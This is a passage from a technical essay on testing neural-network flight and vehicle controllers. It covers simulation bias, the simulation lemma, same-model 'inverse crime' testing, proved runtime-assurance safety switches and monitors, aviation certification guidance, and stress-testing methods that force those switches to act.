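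*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) also supports feedback. It proves that a controller optimised for an estimated model stabilises the true system if the estimate is close enough. The permitted error depends on the system and is tiny for a fragile one, so the theorem is compatible with Doyle's result. An engineer can calculate this error for a linear loop, but there is usually no such formula for a neural network, so the practical way to find its tolerance is to test it on changed dynamics.

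### The bias in picking the best simulated score

Even a model that is right on average makes its best controller look better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. Let ξ stand for the physical parameters of a system, such as its masses and friction, and let J(θ, ξ) be the score of a controller with weights θ. For training on a single simulator, the bias is

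E[max_θ J(θ, ξ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where E is the average over the possible values of ξ. In the first term, a separate winner is available for each ξ, and the term is the average of the winning scores. The second term is the best average that any one controller can achieve across all of them. Choosing afresh for each case can't do worse than making one choice for all, so the difference is never negative.

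Suppose the plant in the worked example has a control effectiveness of either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the score is the negative of the fraction of the error left after one step. An engineer who builds a simulator with either value can find a gain that removes the whole error (2.75 for 0.4, 1.83 for 0.6) and get a perfect score of zero. The best single gain for both values is 1.83, which removes the whole error at 0.6 but leaves 37 percent of it at 0.4, an average of 18 percent. The bias is therefore 0.18, even though the simulators' errors cancel out over many draws.

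Muratore and colleagues also tested controllers on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and another that balances a pole on a cart. Controllers trained on a single model with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Controllers trained on many randomised simulators succeeded in most cases.

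Muratore and colleagues explain such failures by arguing that an optimiser will exploit any flaw in the simulated physics that raises the score. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues had already suggested in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly. The hardware trials are consistent with this explanation, but a controller with thin margins would fail in the same way without having exploited any flaw. The trials do show that solving the simulated task barely predicted success on these two machines.

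The formula also assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If none of the simulators includes a control delay, the average over ξ doesn't include one either, so the calculated bias leaves out the risk from delay. Adding more simulators of the same sort shrinks the bias but still doesn't test the controller with a delay.

### The simulation lemma and what it does not promise

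In reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma links a controller's score on a model to its score on the real system. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002 for systems with a finite number of states. If a model has the same states as the real system, and its rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones for every state and action, then any controller's score on the model is close to its true score.

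Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form now in common use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ discounts later rewards, ε_R is the largest error in the rewards, and ε_T measures the error in the transition probabilities, so that half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The two scores then differ by at most

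ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Because of the square in the second term, the bound grows quickly with the length of time over which rewards matter. With γ = 0.99, that is roughly 100 steps, or five seconds at twenty updates a second, and the highest possible score is 100. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step and its rewards are correct, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing.

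Lobel and Parr show that the old proof overcounts, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. Their corrected bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which comes to about 50 in the same case. No better bound is possible from these assumptions, and their proof uses an example that one can read as a crash. In one system the vehicle collects full reward for ever. In the other it has a 1 percent chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. Over a horizon of 100 steps, that small difference halves the score. They also treat the case where training picks the best controller for the wrong model: it can fall short of the best controller for the real system by up to twice the bound.

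When a controller is tested on the model that trained it, ε_T and ε_R are both zero, and the lemma reduces to the trivial statement that the simulated score equals itself. To apply the lemma to the aircraft, an engineer needs values of ε_T and ε_R for the aircraft, which can only come from data from outside the simulator.

The assumption of shared states also fails for the kind of error in the worked example, because the delayed plant's next state depends on the previous command, which the model's state does not include. Adding the previous command to both states fixes this, but the two systems are deterministic and still move to different next states. Their probabilities therefore don't overlap, ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and the corrected bound is 99 out of 100. The bound is the same whether the model is off by a millimetre or a mile. Lobel and Parr mention related work that avoids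 this by measuring error as distance, but it has to assume that nearby states lead to nearby states.

The requirement that the model be accurate at every state and action is also hard to meet. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that requires accuracy only on average over the recorded data, but adds a penalty for how differently the new controller behaves from the one that collected the data. This closely fits the case of the Skyhunter, because Shukla's group adjusted its model to flights recorded before any network had trained on that model. If a network flies differently from whatever flew the aircraft then, the model's agreement with those recordings is weaker evidence.

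Finally, the lemma is about scores, which are sums of reward over time. A controller could score nearly the same on the model and on the aircraft but still occasionally take the aircraft past its stall angle, if the reward for those moments is only slightly lower. Stability and staying inside a safe zone therefore require separate arguments.

### The inverse crime

In research on inverse problems, testing a method on data from its own model is called an "inverse crime". An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to their cause, such as finding the shape of a hidden object from the waves it scatters. Researchers often test methods on synthetic data, for which they know the right answer. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create the data and to invert them. The mathematicians Colton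 and Kress, who coined the term, warned that this practice leads to trivial success.

*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the practice can produce "much too overconfident solutions", and testing a flight controller on the model that trained it can lead to the same overconfidence. If the controller has a safety switch, the same model may be used to train the network, simulate the aircraft and predict whether each command is safe. Feedback also makes errors more serious in flight control than in image reconstruction, because an error in a command changes the aircraft's next state, which the controller then acts on.

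Wirgin thinks Colton and Kress were too severe. His example is locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even when the same formula creates and inverts the data, the calculation returns infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart, and only one is right. The supposedly trivial test exposes a real defect in the method and suggests a cure, which is to measure at a second frequency. A same-model test can be useful to flight engineers in the same way. Shukla's first imitation network failed on its own model, so it could be rejected without a better simulator. Such a test gives strong evidence against a controller that fails it but only weak evidence for one that passes.

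A second defence is weaker for controllers. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it arguably commits the inverse crime, since one process generated both its training and its test images. It argues that its ranking of training methods should hold even if the absolute results don't, because it compares the methods under equal conditions. The ranking did hold when the blur in the test images changed. But a ranking of controllers can reverse. In the table of gains above, the controller that performs best on the model is the first to become unstable when a delay appears.

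The usual way to avoid the inverse crime is to generate the test data differently. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the body with small electric currents, recommends using an independent model, or at least a much finer grid that does not just subdivide the old one. *AdjointFlow* (2026) applies the idea to a learned method by training on wave data from an eighth-order numerical solver and testing on data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers.

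Changing the solver leaves the physics the same, though, and according to the asteroid paper that is not enough. The test should also use different noise and different assumptions about how the surface scatters light, including some random behaviour. By that standard, testing a network on the six-degree-of-freedom equations after training it on a linear model is only slightly independent if both use the same aerodynamic estimates. A properly independent test would also change those estimates, the delays and the servo response.

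## Proofs of safe switching and the model they assume

Engineers who build safety switches argue that a proof can answer the worry about same-model tests. If they can prove that the switch and the backup controller keep the aircraft safe whatever command the network gives, the network's quality affects only performance. It then doesn't matter if the switch stays idle in simulation, because confidence in it comes from the proof. Hobbs and colleagues argue for runtime assurance in roughly these terms. They say the guarantee holds for any main controller, the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller.

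A proof is also attractive because it is hard to show by testing that a system meets the civil standard. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. At the speed of Shukla's simulator, one computer would need about 180 years to simulate that many hours. Ten thousand computers could do it in a week, but the result would still depend on how well the simulator's equations describe the aircraft.

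### A proof that covers every command

The proof works by induction over time steps. The vehicle starts in the safe zone. At each step, the switch either passes on the network's command, if that command keeps the vehicle in the zone, or hands over to a backup controller that keeps it there. The vehicle therefore stays in the zone at every later step, regardless of how the network chooses its commands.

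The hard part is finding a zone that the vehicle never leaves while the backup controller is in command. One way is to find a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that is at least zero in the safe zone, negative in every forbidden state, and unable to fall below zero under the backup controller. For the car approaching a wall, with distance d, speed v and a braking deceleration of one unit, h = 2d − v² will do. While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v and v falls at the rate 1, so

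h' = −2v + 2v = 0

A car that starts braking when h is zero or greater therefore stops before the wall. Another way is to compute a reachable set, as Lal and colleagues did for their recoverable zone.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a result of this kind for a car that follows another in a single lane. The car can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The safe zone contains the states in which it could still stop a car length short of the car in front, even if that car braked as hard as physically possible. When the network proposes an acceleration a, the switch adds

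(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

to the stopping distance. This covers the ground the car travels before the next check and the extra speed it would then have to lose. At 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared and T at one second, the car needs 40 metres if it brakes now, 60 if it first holds its speed for a second, and 85 if it first accelerates at 5.

KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling physical motion, verified the main theorem in about 15 seconds. The theorem holds for trips of any length and for any values of the constants. It also allows irregular reaction times and varying brake force, as long as both stay within their bounds.

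### Checking the backup plan in flight

Proofs like this one need a backup controller that engineers can analyse in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that removes this requirement by checking the backup controller's plans during operation.

At each step the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a sequence. The switch runs the whole sequence through the dynamic model. It accepts the sequence only if every state is allowed and the vehicle could safely repeat the last command forever. The vehicle then carries out the first command, and the switch stores the rest. If the check fails or takes too long, the vehicle continues with the sequence that the switch accepted earlier. If the switch starts with a safe sequence, it always has one stored, so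 the vehicle stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. A second theorem shows that the switch never interferes if the main controller's commands always leave a way to recover, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the switch accepts that sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s, each with sixteen state variables. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and fly at 807 feet per second towards the opposite side, on course to collide in the middle. The backup controller is a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system covers only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the switch added and a required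 separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, two collided under the networks alone, but all stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart when the switch was added.

### One error in three places

The half-foot margin in the fifteen-aircraft case shows how much the result depends on accurate prediction. At 807 feet per second, an aircraft covers half a foot in less than a thousandth of a second. The switch could allow such a narrow margin because it predicted each path with the same equations that the simulation used to fly it. The 1,500-foot limit leaves real aircraft some room for error, since they would have to come another 1,000 feet closer for a near mid-air collision, but the proof doesn't show whether that is enough.

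Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their reachability checks need an accurate model, but they don't consider this too burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too. That is true, but when the same equations are used to train the network, run the simulator and make the switch's predictions, a single error in them can cause the network to give a bad command, the switch to accept it, and the simulated flight to look fine.

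A small error in the model can break a guarantee. In the example of the car and the wall, if the brakes are 10 percent weaker than the model assumes, a car that starts braking at the edge of the safe zone hits the wall at 32 percent of its original speed. In a simulator with the same wrong constant, it stops just in time. Wrong assumptions about timing and sensing can also break the guarantee. At 20 metres per second, the car travels an extra 10 metres if a check comes half a second late. The proof for the following car assumes the positions and speeds are known, but the Kansas aircraft would have to estimate part of its state with a filter that also relies on the model.

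A shared model also weakens the usual argument for two layers of protection. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the switch misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in a million hours. If the same model error causes both, one could get through as often as once in 1,000 hours. The network's quality therefore still matters, because the switch's model may be wrong each time the switch is needed. Hobbs and colleagues agree that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and can't replace it.

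If the switch's software follows the proved algorithm, engineers don't need thousands of simulated demands to check whether the switching logic is sound. They still need to test whether the aircraft, its sensors and its computer behave as the proof assumes.

### Proofs that allow for model error

Engineers can make the proof allow for some error in the model. They write the model as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where w is a disturbance that may take any value within stated bounds, so the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of one. The switch accepts a command only if the vehicle stays safe for every allowed disturbance. In the example of the car and the wall, assuming brakes 10 percent weaker changes the condition from v² ≤ 2d to v² ≤ 1.8d, so the car has to start braking 11 percent farther from the wall.

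Mehmood and colleagues tested this approach on seven simulated robots. They allowed an error of up to 0.02 in each component of each robot's position and velocity at every step, so the switch had to compute a region containing every state the robots might reach. It represented this region as a zonotope, a many-sided shape that a computer can move and stretch with little computation, and the calculation took about two milliseconds. The regions grew over time because the stored commands were fixed in advance and couldn't correct for the disturbances.

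The robots had simple linear equations, while the F-16s' equations are nonlinear. For the F-16s, the switch simulated each plan only once, with no disturbance, so the fifteen-aircraft result does not allow for model error. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that one existing reachability tool could handle the fifteen-aircraft case, which has 240 state variables.

Someone also has to choose the bounds, and simulating the unaltered model provides no evidence about how large they should be. Some errors can't usefully be handled with a bound. In the earlier example of a control loop with an unmodelled delay and stronger controls, the predicted and actual errors could differ by as much as 2.1 even while the system was inside its safe zone of −1 to 1. A switch that had to allow for a disturbance that large at every step couldn't approve any command in any state. It makes more sense to include the delay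 in the model, but the engineer has to know about it first.

### Monitors that check the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that such a proof establishes a statement about a mathematical model. The result applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, lets a computer check this condition during operation. It uses a proved model to derive arithmetic formulas that compare the system's values at one moment with its values at the next.

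Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a car that must keep its position p above zero. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds. One formula checks that choice by requiring p + Tv > 0. A second kind of formula, the model monitor, checks that the car moves as the model predicts and so is at p + vt after t seconds. If measurements show it elsewhere, the proof no longer applies.

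In the delayed control loop, the model predicted that the first error of 0.3 would shrink to 0.03, but it grew to 0.33. A model monitor that allowed for gusts of up to 0.2 would have raised an alarm after one step, 24 steps before the error left the safe zone.

A model monitor can detect an error only after the vehicle has started to behave differently. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the backup controller could still recover if it acted at the start of the violation, but only "in the model", and the alarm means that the model may be wrong. Strict monitors can also raise alarms constantly. The 2019 overview derives two monitors for a bouncing ball, one of which allows for uncertainty, and a real ball violates both. In a same-model test, the simulator follows the model, so the monitor has nothing to detect. Such a test can't measure how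 often the monitor would raise false alarms in flight or how late a true alarm would come.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise want runtime monitors to check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. They caution that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate.

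### A proved car controller meets a simulator

In the car study, the problem came with a written specification and an existing driving simulator, highway-env. Prebet and colleagues based their proof on the specification and then found that the simulator departed from it, a mismatch they call the "model2sim gap". In the supplied configuration, the network's "brake" command lowered the car's target speed and didn't apply the brakes directly. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to the command by speeding up towards a new target of 15.

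They corrected this setting and trained a new network, which completed 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. According to slides by Prebet and colleagues, the network also had no crashes with a monitor derived from the proof. The monitor lowered the average score from 17.63 to 16.72, so it must have overridden some commands, but the crash counts don't show that the monitor was needed.

A verification program then found 14,917 regions of situations in which the network's command would break the proved safety condition. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the unchanged simulator, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. Next, Prebet and colleagues made the car in front brake hard and limited the network's car to the weakest brakes the specification allows. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trips without the monitor and in none with it.

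This is good evidence for the proof, because the monitor protected the car from a network that was almost useless in the new conditions, which still met the proof's assumptions. It is also a clear example of a network whose faults did not show up in simulation. The simulated cars followed a model designed for studying traffic congestion and rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergencies. Prebet and colleagues also blame the simulator's full-strength brakes and its narrow choice of starting conditions.

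Training a second network with frequent emergency braking helped less than random tests suggested. The network had no crashes in 1,000 random trips behind a braking car, but starting points picked by the verification program still led to 8,713 crashes with braking cars and 4,852 in the default simulator. These aren't crash rates, since the program deliberately looked for dangerous starting points, but they show that 1,000 random trips can miss many situations that end in a crash.

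In 221 of these cases the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the theorem rules out. The simulator caused these crashes by calculating motion in steps of a tenth of a second, and they disappeared when the steps were made finer. The simulator also differed so much from the proved model that, in most situations, a full model monitor would have switched off one of the two safeguards, a shield that limits the network to safe actions. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the monitor to a check that the car was still in the safe zone. This kept the shield working but removed the comparison between predicted and measured motion, the part of the monitor that can reveal a wrong model. They treated their own model as correct throughout, but concede that in practice the simulator is sometimes right instead. For an aircraft, determining which is right requires flight data.

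### What certification guidance asks for

ASTM International's F3269 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It surrounds the complex function with a monitor, a switch and recovery functions. The case for safety then depends mainly on these simpler parts, so the accuracy of their model matters even more.

Aviation authorities are still working out what to require of the learned component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has concentrated on individual applications and handles novel questions through issue papers, which set out how a particular project can show compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. It published a first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according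 to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore excludes, on both counts, a network trained by reinforcement learning to fly an unmanned aircraft by itself. A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June comes closer to covering such a network, because it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. The draft is guidance, not a rule, and comments on it closed on 12 August.

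In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions a regulator might ask an applicant: whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the training data were representative, and how the operator will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour in service. The paper sets no standard for how closely a simulator must match the aircraft, but the questions are still relevant to simulator accuracy. When a network learns in a simulator, its training data are the simulator's output, so they are only as representative as the dynamic model. An applicant would need flight measurements to show that the model is good enough, and could use a model monitor to keep checking it in service.

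## Simulations that force the safety switch to act

Even after engineers prove a switching rule, they must check that the finished software follows it, that it acts soon enough on the flight computer, and that the backup controller can handle the states in which it takes over. They learn this from cases where the switch has to act, but a well-trained network produces few of them when simulated on the dynamics it was trained on. Some teams have therefore created such cases deliberately by installing a bad controller, stopping training early, searching for rare failures or corrupting the network's inputs.

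### What a silent switch shows

Suppose the network makes at most one demand in an hour of flight. The chance of losing the aircraft in that hour is then

P(loss) = P(demand) × P(switch fails | demand)

where the bar means "given". A failure of the switch includes acting too late or handing over to a backup controller that can't recover.

Quiet hours are evidence only about the first factor, the rate of demands on the switch. If demands arrive at random at a steady rate, T hours without one put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/T on that rate, so 1,000 quiet hours suggest fewer than three demands per 1,000 hours. This bound holds only for the equations, courses and gusts used in the simulator. Quiet hours also show that the switch doesn't interfere needlessly, which matters to a team that wants its network to fly. They don't show that the switch works, because a disconnected switch would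 leave the same record.

The second factor needs demands. If the switch fails on any one demand with probability q, it handles k independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − q)^k. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Demands handled without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failing a demand |
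|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 3 | 63% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the demands are independent and a fair sample of those the aircraft will meet. Fifty-nine passes round the same simulated corner with the same gusts therefore count as only one demand. Nobody can calculate a bound for the sharp-turn laps in Kansas because Lal and colleagues counted steps instead of demands.

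Better training makes the evidence take longer to collect. If a network places a demand on the switch every 10 hours, collecting 59 demands takes 590 hours. If further training cuts the rate to one every 1,000 hours, collecting the same number takes 59,000 hours. Shukla's software simulator could run that in about four days, but a hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs in real time and would need almost seven years.

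The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated the testing of a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could even make the vehicle less safe while making the controller safer by itself. This can happen when training removes the errors the monitor catches easily and leaves the ones it misses. If demands fall from 1 in 100 trips to 1 in 200, but the monitor's failures rise from 1 in 10 demands to 3 in 10, losses rise from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1.5 in 1,000. A monitor's good record with an early version of a network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with the final version.

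Engineers can also argue for a small second factor without counting. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems that pair a complex component, presumed to have faults, with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that its designers can plausibly call it perfect. A proved switch with a simple backup controller could serve as the simple component. A few forced demands can still expose a mistake in the software that implements the proved rule.

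### A power-grid controller that never triggered its switch

The clearest published case of a silent switch comes from electrical engineering. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes BC-Simplex, a Simplex system built for a microgrid, which is a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The neural network controls the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which must stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The backup is a conventional regulator that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the load.

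A barrier certificate h, negative in unsafe states, proves that the backup keeps the voltage within its limits. At each control step of 3.2 milliseconds, the switch uses the present value of h and its rates of change to estimate what h will be one step later under the network's command, then subtracts the estimate's largest possible error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if any state variable could leave its permitted range within one step.

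The team trained the network on a million simulated steps in MATLAB, a program for numerical computation, and tested it in RTDS, an industrial simulator that models power systems in more detail and in real time. To check that the two simulations agreed, they ran the backup controller in both from 100 random starting states for each of three grid configurations. The voltages differed by an average of 0.04 to 0.12 percent, depending on the configuration, and by at most 0.21 percent. The RTDS test was therefore close to a test on the training model, except for a delay of one control step because the network ran on an off-campus computer.

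The switch never acted in the performance runs, 100 for each configuration. Damare and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is "well-trained", which is a fair description of the network. In the first configuration, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, against 102.3 for the backup. But the training score also included a penalty of 1,000 for any command that would trigger the switch, so the network had learned to avoid the commands that would have tested it. A hundred runs without a trigger imply an upper bound of about 3 percent on the chance that the switch is needed in a given run, but they don't limit how likely it is to fail when needed.

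The team then tested the switch with a deliberately bad controller that sent the same command at every step, regardless of the grid's state. This drove the voltage past the limit of 494.4 volts. Over 100 runs, the switch acted after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage crossed the limit after 130.2 steps, almost three steps (about 9 milliseconds) later.

The test shows, as Damare and colleagues intended, that the switch isn't too cautious. It also shows that the switch is connected and acts in time against a steady drift. But the 100 runs are too alike to count as 100 demands on the switch. The voltage followed much the same path each time, and the level at which the switch acted varied by only about a quarter of a volt. A controller that ignores its inputs resembles a frozen program more than a trained network, whose mistakes may be sudden. The margin also depends on accurate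 prediction. The switch acted 0.46 percent below the limit, and in this configuration the two simulators never differed by more than 0.08 percent. A real grid that differed more from the model could use up the margin.

The team searched for starting states, close to ordinary ones, at which a trained network's own command would trigger the switch. From 100,000 initial states for each configuration, the team found 8, 6 and 5 such states. All of them led to an unsafe voltage when the network ran alone, and none did with the switch in place.

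These demands are better evidence than the stuck controller because they come from the network that would be in control. They also show that the quiet runs had established little. If random starts led to such states as often as the search found them in the worst configuration, 100 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including one. But even if the 19 successes were a fair sample, they would only put an upper bound of 15 percent on the switch's failure rate, and the search selected these cases because they were unusual. For instance, it altered all the measured variables together, and the team concede that a real attacker might be able to change only some of them. A sensor fault might also affect only some.

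The team then used the bad states to retrain the networks while the backup was in control. When the backup kept control long enough after each demand, the retrained networks no longer made a dangerous error at any of them. Testing a revised switch on those demands therefore requires keeping the old networks or searching again. The tests also don't show how the switch performs with noise or uncertain dynamics, which Damare and colleagues list as future work.

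### Networks that have not finished learning

A network that still makes mistakes can trigger the safety switch without a search for situations that do so. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier design in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, using a simulated rover, a small disc-shaped robot that drives to a target among twelve obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can stop from that speed in 20 centimetres. The switch hands control to the backup if the network's next command would leave the rover unable to stop at least a set distance from every obstacle.

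The network had trained for five million steps in the same simulator with the same obstacles, and was penalized heavily for triggering the switch, but it still triggered it in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. Testing a network on the dynamics it was trained on can therefore still force the switch to act. Steering between obstacles leaves more room for mistakes than holding a straight course at constant altitude, and from many starting points the rover has to pass the obstacles, which don't move. If the switch prevented a collision in all 456 runs, as its design guarantees when its model is exact, and those runs were independent, they would put an upper bound of 0.7 percent on its chance of failure in that simulator.

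The switch had to act less often as the experiment went on, because the software retrained the network whenever the backup was in control. Phan and colleagues later ran the original and retrained networks alone from the same 1,000 starting points. The original network gave a command that would have triggered the switch in 100 runs, and the retrained network did so in 8. At these rates, a tester who wants 59 runs that trigger the switch needs about 590 runs with the original network and about 7,400 with the retrained one.

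The team deliberately stopped the initial training early for a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The backup only turns the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin it has already delivered. Of the first 400 runs, 250 triggered the switch. Retraining then prevented any triggers in the remaining 9,600 runs.

Phan and colleagues justify stopping training early by saying that such poor controllers can arise in practice, for example when the model used in training doesn't match the patient. But a mismatch makes the network's doses wrong and may also make the switch's predictions about them wrong. Early stopping reproduces only the bad doses, because the switch's model still describes the simulated patient correctly. The team leave deviations between model and plant to future work.

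A third experiment, with an inverted pendulum, shows that how often the switch acts depends heavily on the training method. For some networks, the software replaced every command that would have triggered the switch with the backup's command, and trained the network on the replacement. For others, it kept the bad command as a training example and attached a penalty. All the networks trained for a million steps on the same dynamics. In 1,000 test runs, the networks trained on replacements triggered the switch every time, and those trained with penalties never did. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms. Training and testing on the same dynamics therefore doesn't keep the switch idle unless training also discourages the commands that the switch rejects.

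### Searching for rare failures

A fully trained network may fail so rarely that ordinary simulation never shows a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study of this problem, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have had a 6.5 percent chance of showing no falls. In a second task, a simulated racing car hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes.

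The testers found falls faster by learning from weaker versions of the same network. During training, the software recorded each starting position and whether the humanoid fell. A second network learned from these records to estimate the chance of a fall from any starting position. The testers then drew many random positions, ran the fully trained humanoid from the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until it fell. The typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000.

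Such a search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. To estimate that, the team chose risky starting positions more often than random tests would and gave each resulting failure a proportionally smaller weight. A failure from a position chosen 1,000 times too often counts as one thousandth of a failure. On average, the weighted failure rate equals the true rate in the simulator. Estimating that rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random tests.

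One comparison relevant to silent switches aimed to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid network, saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so the random tests could not rank them. The weighted method picked a network that was more than three times as reliable as the one the random tests picked.

The same approach could find situations where a safety switch needs to act, since a switch should have acted in most of the cases where an unprotected network fails. However, the method assumes that the weak and final versions of the network fail in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues say that it doesn't work when the failures are entirely different. This assumption matters even more for a switch, because the errors that remain after training may be the ones a monitor handles worst. A simpler method, which restarted the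 final network from positions where it had failed in training, found no failures for one humanoid because the network had learned to handle all of those positions, though it still fell from others. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) modifies the original method by learning only from failures in the last phase of training.

Adaptive stress testing searches through whole sequences of events instead of starting positions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a learning algorithm choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the actions of other pilots, and reward it for causing a failure. The total reward has these parts:

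- At each step, the algorithm receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Likely disturbances therefore cost it little and freakish ones cost it a lot.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so maximizing the total reward finds the most likely route to a failure. The algorithm doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test. Without the probability terms, the search could nearly always produce a crash, including crashes that no controller could avoid. In the paper's example, an oncoming car swerves into one's lane at the last moment.

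The team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, while the FAA was still developing it. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search produced near collisions in 18 of the 100 realistic encounters it started from. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advice, so the lower one began its climb from beneath the other. In others, a pilot briefly flew against the advice before obeying it. The team judged several of the 18 very unlikely in real operations, including one where an aircraft turned fast while the other descended steeply.

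The algorithm tried many variations of each encounter and kept the worst, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. In nearly six million simulated encounters without a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 17 times in 100,000. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was possible from the starting positions or the search missed it, so those encounters don't count as passes.

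Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to the software that predicts an airliner's path. It found more failures than simpler searches did, and those failures were more likely to occur. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, say that the method misses very sparse failures and tends to return failures similar to those it has already found. The second fault matters for the bound on the switch, because 59 variations of one failure are far from equivalent to 59 independent demands. They propose exploring widely in a fast, crude simulator and using the results to direct fewer runs in a slow, detailed one. They report only preliminary results, from a toy problem on a grid.

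A tester could use such a search to test a flight controller's safety switch by rewarding it for finding gusts and sensor errors that make the switch act late. The likelihoods would be only as good as the statistics behind them. Lee and colleagues estimated the likelihoods of pilots' actions from a large body of radar data, but kept the sensors free of noise and the aircraft's equations fixed. A search can vary only the quantities its designers give it, so it can't expose an error in aerodynamic constants that stay fixed.

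### Faults in what the controller perceives

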